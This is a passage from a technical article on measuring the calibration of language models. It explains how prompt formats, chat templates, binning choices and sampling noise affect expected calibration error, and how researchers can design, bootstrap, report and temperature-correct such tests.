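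Identical prompts remove this problem and are better for claims about training, but they don't guarantee a fair test. Müller and colleagues found that the same prompt can produce a much higher format probability in one model than in the other.

Normalising removes the format probability from a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, and testing several prompts shows whether the result depends on the wording. A complete design would test both models with and without the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three of these four combinations, leaving out the base model with the template. Testing that combination would show whether the role markers raise ECE without instruction tuning, but the result would be hard to interpret if the base model had rarely or never seen the markers in training.

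Another approach also keeps the answer identical. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) feed a tuned model's response into its base model and use the average probability of the response's tokens as the confidence. They also trained a small component to estimate this confidence from the tuned model's internal state, to avoid running the full base model on each response. Across five datasets and three model families, their methods reduced ECE by an average of 42.90% compared with the best alternatives that need no correct answers for training. A reduction of that size would lower an ECE of 0.20 to about 0.11.

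Both confidences refer to the same response, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the improvement. The result supports the view that base models contain useful information about confidence that tuning distorts. It doesn't show that a base model would be well calibrated on its own answers, which may be less accurate and differ in form.

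## Checks that a calibration claim needs

A single ECE value describes one model on one set of questions, with one prompt format, readout and scorer. Broader claims need more tests, and the type of claim determines which ones.

| Claim | Models to test | Formats to test | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployed system is calibrated | The system itself | Its own prompt, template and scorer | ECE on questions like those its users ask |
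| A model is calibrated | The model | A stated set | Median, range and worst case |
| One model is better calibrated than another | Both | The same set for both | The gap in each format |
| Training changed a model's calibration | The model before and after training | The same set for both, with and without the chat template | The gap in each format and how much it varies |

A company that sends every question through one template needs to test calibration only with that template, but it needs to repeat the test when it changes the prompt, the template or the model. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about accuracy. It recommends comparing models by each model's accuracy with its best prompt when choosing one for an application with a fixed prompt, and using the average over many prompts when developers present a new model.

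The claim that a model is "well calibrated on MMLU" is too broad unless the researcher names the prompt formats used. To claim that training changed calibration, the researcher must also test the model before and after that training in every format, as He and colleagues did with Llama models.

### Crossing models with formats

In a crossed design, researchers test every model with every format. They can then split the ECE of model $m$ in format $f$ into five parts:

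$$\text{ECE}(m,f) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_f + \gamma_{mf} + \varepsilon_{mf}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all the tests. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average is from $\mu$, and the format effect $\beta_f$ is how far the format's average is from $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mf}$ is the extra error, positive or negative, that appears only when this model is used with this format. The last term is the sampling error from using a limited number of questions.

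If two models receive the same format, $\beta_f$ cancels out of the gap between them. A format that raises every model's ECE by 0.05 doesn't affect the comparison. An interaction can reverse it, as in this invented example:

| Format | Model A | Model B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, letters | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Plain text, letters in brackets | 0.06 | 0.12 | +0.06 |
| Chat template | 0.05 | 0.13 | +0.08 |
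| Options before the question | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.11 | +0.03 |

A is clearly better calibrated than B in three formats and clearly worse in the fourth. The average gap of 0.03 suggests that A is slightly better, but no format has a gap close to that size. The overall average ECE is 0.095, the model effects are −0.015 for A and +0.015 for B, and the effect of the fourth format is +0.035. Without an interaction between model and format, A would have an ECE of 0.115 in the fourth format and B would have 0.145.

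The choice of summary also changes which model looks better. Model A has the lower median ECE (0.055 against 0.11), but its ECE ranges from 0.04 to 0.17, while model B's ranges from 0.09 to 0.13. Someone who controls the format should prefer A, but someone whose users write their own prompts might prefer B because its worst case is better. A paper that reports each model's ECE in every format lets both readers decide.

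Such reversals also occur in real results. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense tested the Gemma 3 4B base model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU. Gemma had the higher ECE when they scored the token for the letter alone (7.40 against 4.19 percentage points), but the lower ECE when they scored the token that combines the space and letter (1.74 against 3.77). Gemma's average ECE over the two tokens is only 0.59 points higher than Llama's.

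The effect of a prompt's wording on accuracy also depends on the model. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction, the accuracy of Flan-T5-large fell by 28 points on average, while the larger Flan-T5-XL's rose by 46. Both models are old, but the example shows why a researcher can't measure a format's effect on one model and subtract it from another's score.

Researchers can't tell an interaction from sampling error with only one ECE for each combination. They need a separate estimate of how much ECE varies by chance.

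### Why chance raises ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero. By chance, its answers will be right slightly too often in some bins and not often enough in others. ECE averages the absolute sizes of these gaps, so they don't cancel out.

In a bin with $n$ answers and a true accuracy of $a$, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected ECE is therefore roughly

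$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2\,a_m(1-a_m)}{\pi\,|B_m|}}.$$

Suppose all the model's confidences are close to 0.8, and the bins hold equal numbers of answers. The formula then gives these values:

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

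Doubling the number of bins has the same effect as halving the number of questions. The values are lower when most answers fall into a few bins or when accuracy is close to 1, so a real model can score below 0.009 on the full MMLU test.

Binning can also understate calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that binning can't raise a model's true calibration error and may hide almost all of it. They construct an extreme case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier after correcting its confidences. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

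A higher ECE with more bins could therefore be real error that wider bins had hidden, or it could be chance. Researchers can reduce the chance part by correcting for it. For the squared calibration error, Kumar, Liang and Ma recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each bin:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

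If a bin holds 50 answers with a confidence of 0.80 and 37 are right, its accuracy is 0.74 and the squared gap is 0.0036. The correction for sampling noise is 0.74 × 0.26 / 49 = 0.0039, slightly more than the squared gap. A six-point difference in a bin this small is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

Without the correction, the bias in the squared error is on the order of the number of bins divided by the number of questions. For a given relative precision, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of bins with the uncorrected estimator, but only to the square root of the number of bins with the corrected one. These guarantees apply to models that output a limited set of confidences. Verbalised confidence nearly meets this condition, since models use few of the available numbers and each can have its own bin. Token confidence can take any value, so binning can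 still hide some of its error.

The formula corrects the squared error and doesn't apply directly to ordinary ECE. Kumar, Liang and Ma also offer a correction for ordinary ECE, but they describe it as a heuristic without guarantees. A simple alternative is to estimate the chance level by simulation. The researcher keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and then calculates ECE. The average over 1,000 repetitions estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have on a test of that size. An observed ECE of 0.05 is weak evidence of miscalibration if this average is 0.045.

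Smooth calibration error avoids bins altogether. It is the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(c_i)(z_i - c_i)$$

over all weighting functions $w$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the confidence itself. Unlike ECE, it can change only slightly when a confidence changes slightly, which would help with verbalised confidences that sit on the edge of a bin. Chance still makes the measure positive for a perfectly calibrated model, so it needs a simulated baseline too.

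### How much of a spread is noise

Chance also creates differences between formats. For the perfectly calibrated model described earlier, with 500 questions and ten bins, the standard deviation of ECE is about 0.011. If a researcher tested it in ten formats with independent errors, the highest and lowest ECEs would differ by about 0.033 on average, even if format had no effect. The lowest would be about 0.017 below the average, so a researcher who reported only the best format would appear to have improved calibration.

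Using the same questions in every format reduces this noise, because hard questions lower accuracy in all of them. Karmakar and Chatterjee drew 500 questions from each dataset once and used them for every model, prompt and confidence wording. This allows a paired bootstrap like the one Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense used, extended here to two models and several formats:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
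2. Recalculate the ECE of both models in every format on those questions.
3. Record the gap in each format, the median gap and the difference between the largest and smallest gaps.
4. Repeat this 1,000 or more times and take the middle 95% of each recorded value as its interval.

Resampling the questions separately for each model loses the benefit of pairing and usually makes the intervals too wide. If the interval for the gap is entirely above zero in one format and entirely below zero in another, the reversal is unlikely to be sampling error. With many formats, a few intervals will exclude zero by chance, so the researcher should also correct for the number of comparisons.

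Bootstrapping tends to inflate ECE because each resample adds chance error to what is already in the data. For the perfectly calibrated model, the average bootstrap ECE would be about 0.064, compared with 0.045 in the original tests. A bootstrap interval for a single ECE can therefore be too high. Much of this bias cancels in the ECE gap between two similarly calibrated models, but less cancels if one is badly calibrated. Reporting the gap in Brier score as well is useful because the Brier score is a simple average over questions and doesn't have this bias.

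The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that it doesn't show what would happen with another sample of models, datasets or prompts. To generalise to untested formats, a researcher needs enough formats to estimate how much calibration varies between them, and four are too few for a precise estimate.

### Choosing formats without choosing the result

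Researchers began testing many prompts at once because of problems with accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a grammar of plausible formats. Each field in a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a placeholder for the text. The grammar varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering without changing the words. It excludes unnatural combinations, such as putting all the fields on one line but adding a line break after each label.

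The median difference between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points across 53 tasks, each tested in ten random formats. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

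FormatSpread, a programme by Sclar and colleagues, searches for the best and worst formats within a fixed budget. It tries formats on small batches of questions and runs more tests on those that look most extreme. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats for less than $10 per task on average.

This search can't be applied directly to ECE. It updates its estimate after each right or wrong answer, which works because accuracy is an average over questions. ECE must be calculated on a whole set, and small batches inflate it, so formats tested on few questions would look badly calibrated. Searching by Brier score and then measuring ECE on a full set of new questions would avoid this.

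Mizrahi and colleagues used a different shortcut for commercial models. They gave each question one randomly chosen paraphrase of the instructions and repeated this 20 times to estimate average accuracy over the paraphrases. This would also work for the Brier score, but it can make ECE too low. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time in half the formats and 70% in the other half. Its ECE is 0.10 in every format, but zero on the pooled answers. Researchers should calculate ECE separately for each format before averaging.

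A benchmark's original prompt can also skew results. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, for four older OpenAI models, accuracy with the original instructions was higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. A fair set of prompts could combine the benchmark's own prompt, the format the model's developer recommends, and formats drawn at random from a published grammar.

The researcher should fix this set of formats, and the rules for dropping one, before seeing any ECE. A researcher can reasonably drop a format if its parse rate is below a stated threshold, as long as the paper lists the dropped format. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded their changed output format from their measure of prompt sensitivity because their scorer had failed on it in one dataset. Repairing the scorer and keeping the format would have been better, because a model might really be sensitive to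 it.

It is legitimate to compare prompts and select the best one for an application, but the final score has to come from questions that weren't used in the selection. Mizrahi and colleagues give the same advice for accuracy.

Testing two models on all of MMLU in each of eight formats takes 224,672 requests. With token confidence, each request needs only one next-token prediction, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per request. Using 2,000 questions reduces the total to 32,000 requests but raises the chance level of ECE in the earlier example from about 0.009 to 0.023. A small pilot can identify formats with low parse rates or low format probabilities, so the researcher can repair them before running the full test.

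Researchers can also test fewer formats by choosing a balanced subset. Four two-way choices, such as whether to use a chat template or plain text and whether to include brackets, produce 16 combinations. A researcher can pick eight of these so that each setting appears four times and each pair of settings from different choices appears twice. These eight are enough to estimate the average effect of each choice, but they can't separate all the interactions between choices.

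### Settings in lm-evaluation-harness

Researchers can set up many of these tests in lm-evaluation-harness without writing new code. Its guide to chat templates describes these settings:

| Choice | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | `--apply_chat_template` | Adds the model's role markers and removes the space before the answer |
| Solved examples | `--num_fewshot` | Sets the number of examples |
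| Layout of examples | `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` | Stops the program from turning examples into separate messages |
| System prompt | `--system_instruction` | Adds a system message at the start |
| Layout of the question | `task@format`, for example `my_task@mcqa` | Changes how the question and options appear |
| Start of the reply | `gen_prefix` in the task file | Adds text after the assistant marker |

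A researcher comparing a model with and without its chat template can set `--fewshot_as_multiturn` to false to keep the layout of the examples the same, and use `gen_prefix` to end both prompts with the same text. They still need to check the space before the answer in the final tokens.

Some tests, such as MMLU in its usual form, need the probabilities of given answers. The program can run these tests only through services that accept a single string of text, not those that accept only a list of messages.

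### What to publish

The names of a model, a benchmark and a metric are not enough to repeat a calibration test. A paper or its data files should include the following:

| Item | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received and its token numbers | Check the markers, spacing and scored token |
| The template version and system prompt | Rebuild the prompt after the developer changes the template |
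| The probability of every valid label for each question | Calculate both raw and normalised confidence |
| The confidence question and scale | Compare it with other wordings |
| The scorer's rules and the parse rate for each test | Look for missing or wrongly marked answers |
| The number of questions, type of bins and options counted | Recalculate ECE and its chance level |
| Accuracy, Brier score and average confidence minus accuracy | See whether confidence or accuracy changed |
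| Raw outputs, software versions and sampling settings | Score the answers again or repeat the test |

Much of this matches Karmakar and Chatterjee's advice. They ask researchers to state whether token confidence is raw or normalised, to publish the scorer's rules with the prompt, and to keep the full text of every response. They also recommend testing verbalised confidence with at least two wordings that differ in scale, grammatical form and output format. Researchers should report parse rates separately for each model, dataset and prompt.

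Normalised confidence is a sensible measure for comparing papers' claims about how well a model chooses between answers, but developers whose application acts on raw probabilities need the expected calibration error (ECE) of those probabilities. Publishing the probability of each label covers both cases.

The number of tokens the software returned also matters. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the 200 most probable tokens, and on MMLU-Pro these included all ten answer letters for only 78.6% of the questions. The missing letters had very little probability, so the effect on normalised confidence was small. A service that returns only 20 tokens could leave out more letters.

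Researchers can't always meet these standards with commercial models. Mizrahi and colleagues left such models out of their main tests partly because the services reportedly alter prompts in undisclosed ways. They also note that the papers introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini omit the instruction templates used to get their results. When testing a commercial model, a researcher can publish the messages sent, the date and the model version, and make a claim about the service instead of the model alone.

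### Does a fitted temperature work in other formats?

Developers often correct a model's confidence after training with temperature scaling. They divide the model's score $z_k$ for each answer by a single number, the temperature $T$, before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which lowers confidence in the top answer without changing which answer that is. Developers choose $T$ by testing values on questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this use of temperature from the more common one in language models, where users set a sampling temperature by hand to make generated text more or less varied. Cox and colleagues warn that a high sampling temperature can make a model systematically underconfident, so papers should report both temperatures.

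A temperature that corrects calibration in one format can worsen it in another. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a confidence of 0.90 in one format and is right 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75 and removes the calibration error of 0.15. In a second format, the model's confidence is already 0.75 and it is also right 75% of the time. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 0.63 and creates an error of 0.12.

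There is little direct evidence about how often this happens in language models. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits its corrections separately for each model and dataset. It uses the same prompts and solved examples for fitting and testing, so its results don't show what would happen with a new format. *Thermometer* (2024) presents a trained method that predicts a suitable temperature for a task without labelled answers. The method transfers to other datasets and to models of different sizes in the same family, but the paper doesn't test transfer between prompt formats.

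The closest test used models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) fitted a temperature with a single prompt, such as "a photo of a" followed by the category. That temperature also worked for other prompts, written by people or by a machine. The result is encouraging, but these prompts only describe the categories and don't affect whether the model replies with a letter or a sentence, which is a major source of variation in language models.

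Training may transfer across prompt wordings better than a single fitted number does. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution with one prompt template, then tested them with reworded prompts. For the larger models, the error varied by at most 0.06 between four wordings. The smallest models were more sensitive. For Qwen3 1.7B, the error was 1.10 when the prompt gave the distribution in JSON and 0.53 to 0.73 with the other wordings. This task measures whether the numbers follow the requested distribution, so it doesn't show that the calibration of confidence in factual answers would transfer as well.

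To test whether a temperature works across formats, researchers should fit one in each format on one set of questions and apply each temperature in every format on another set. They can then compare each format's ECE under its own temperature with its ECE under temperatures fitted in other formats. If the difference is larger than sampling error, the correction depends on the format as well as the model, and the developer has to refit it whenever the prompt format changes.
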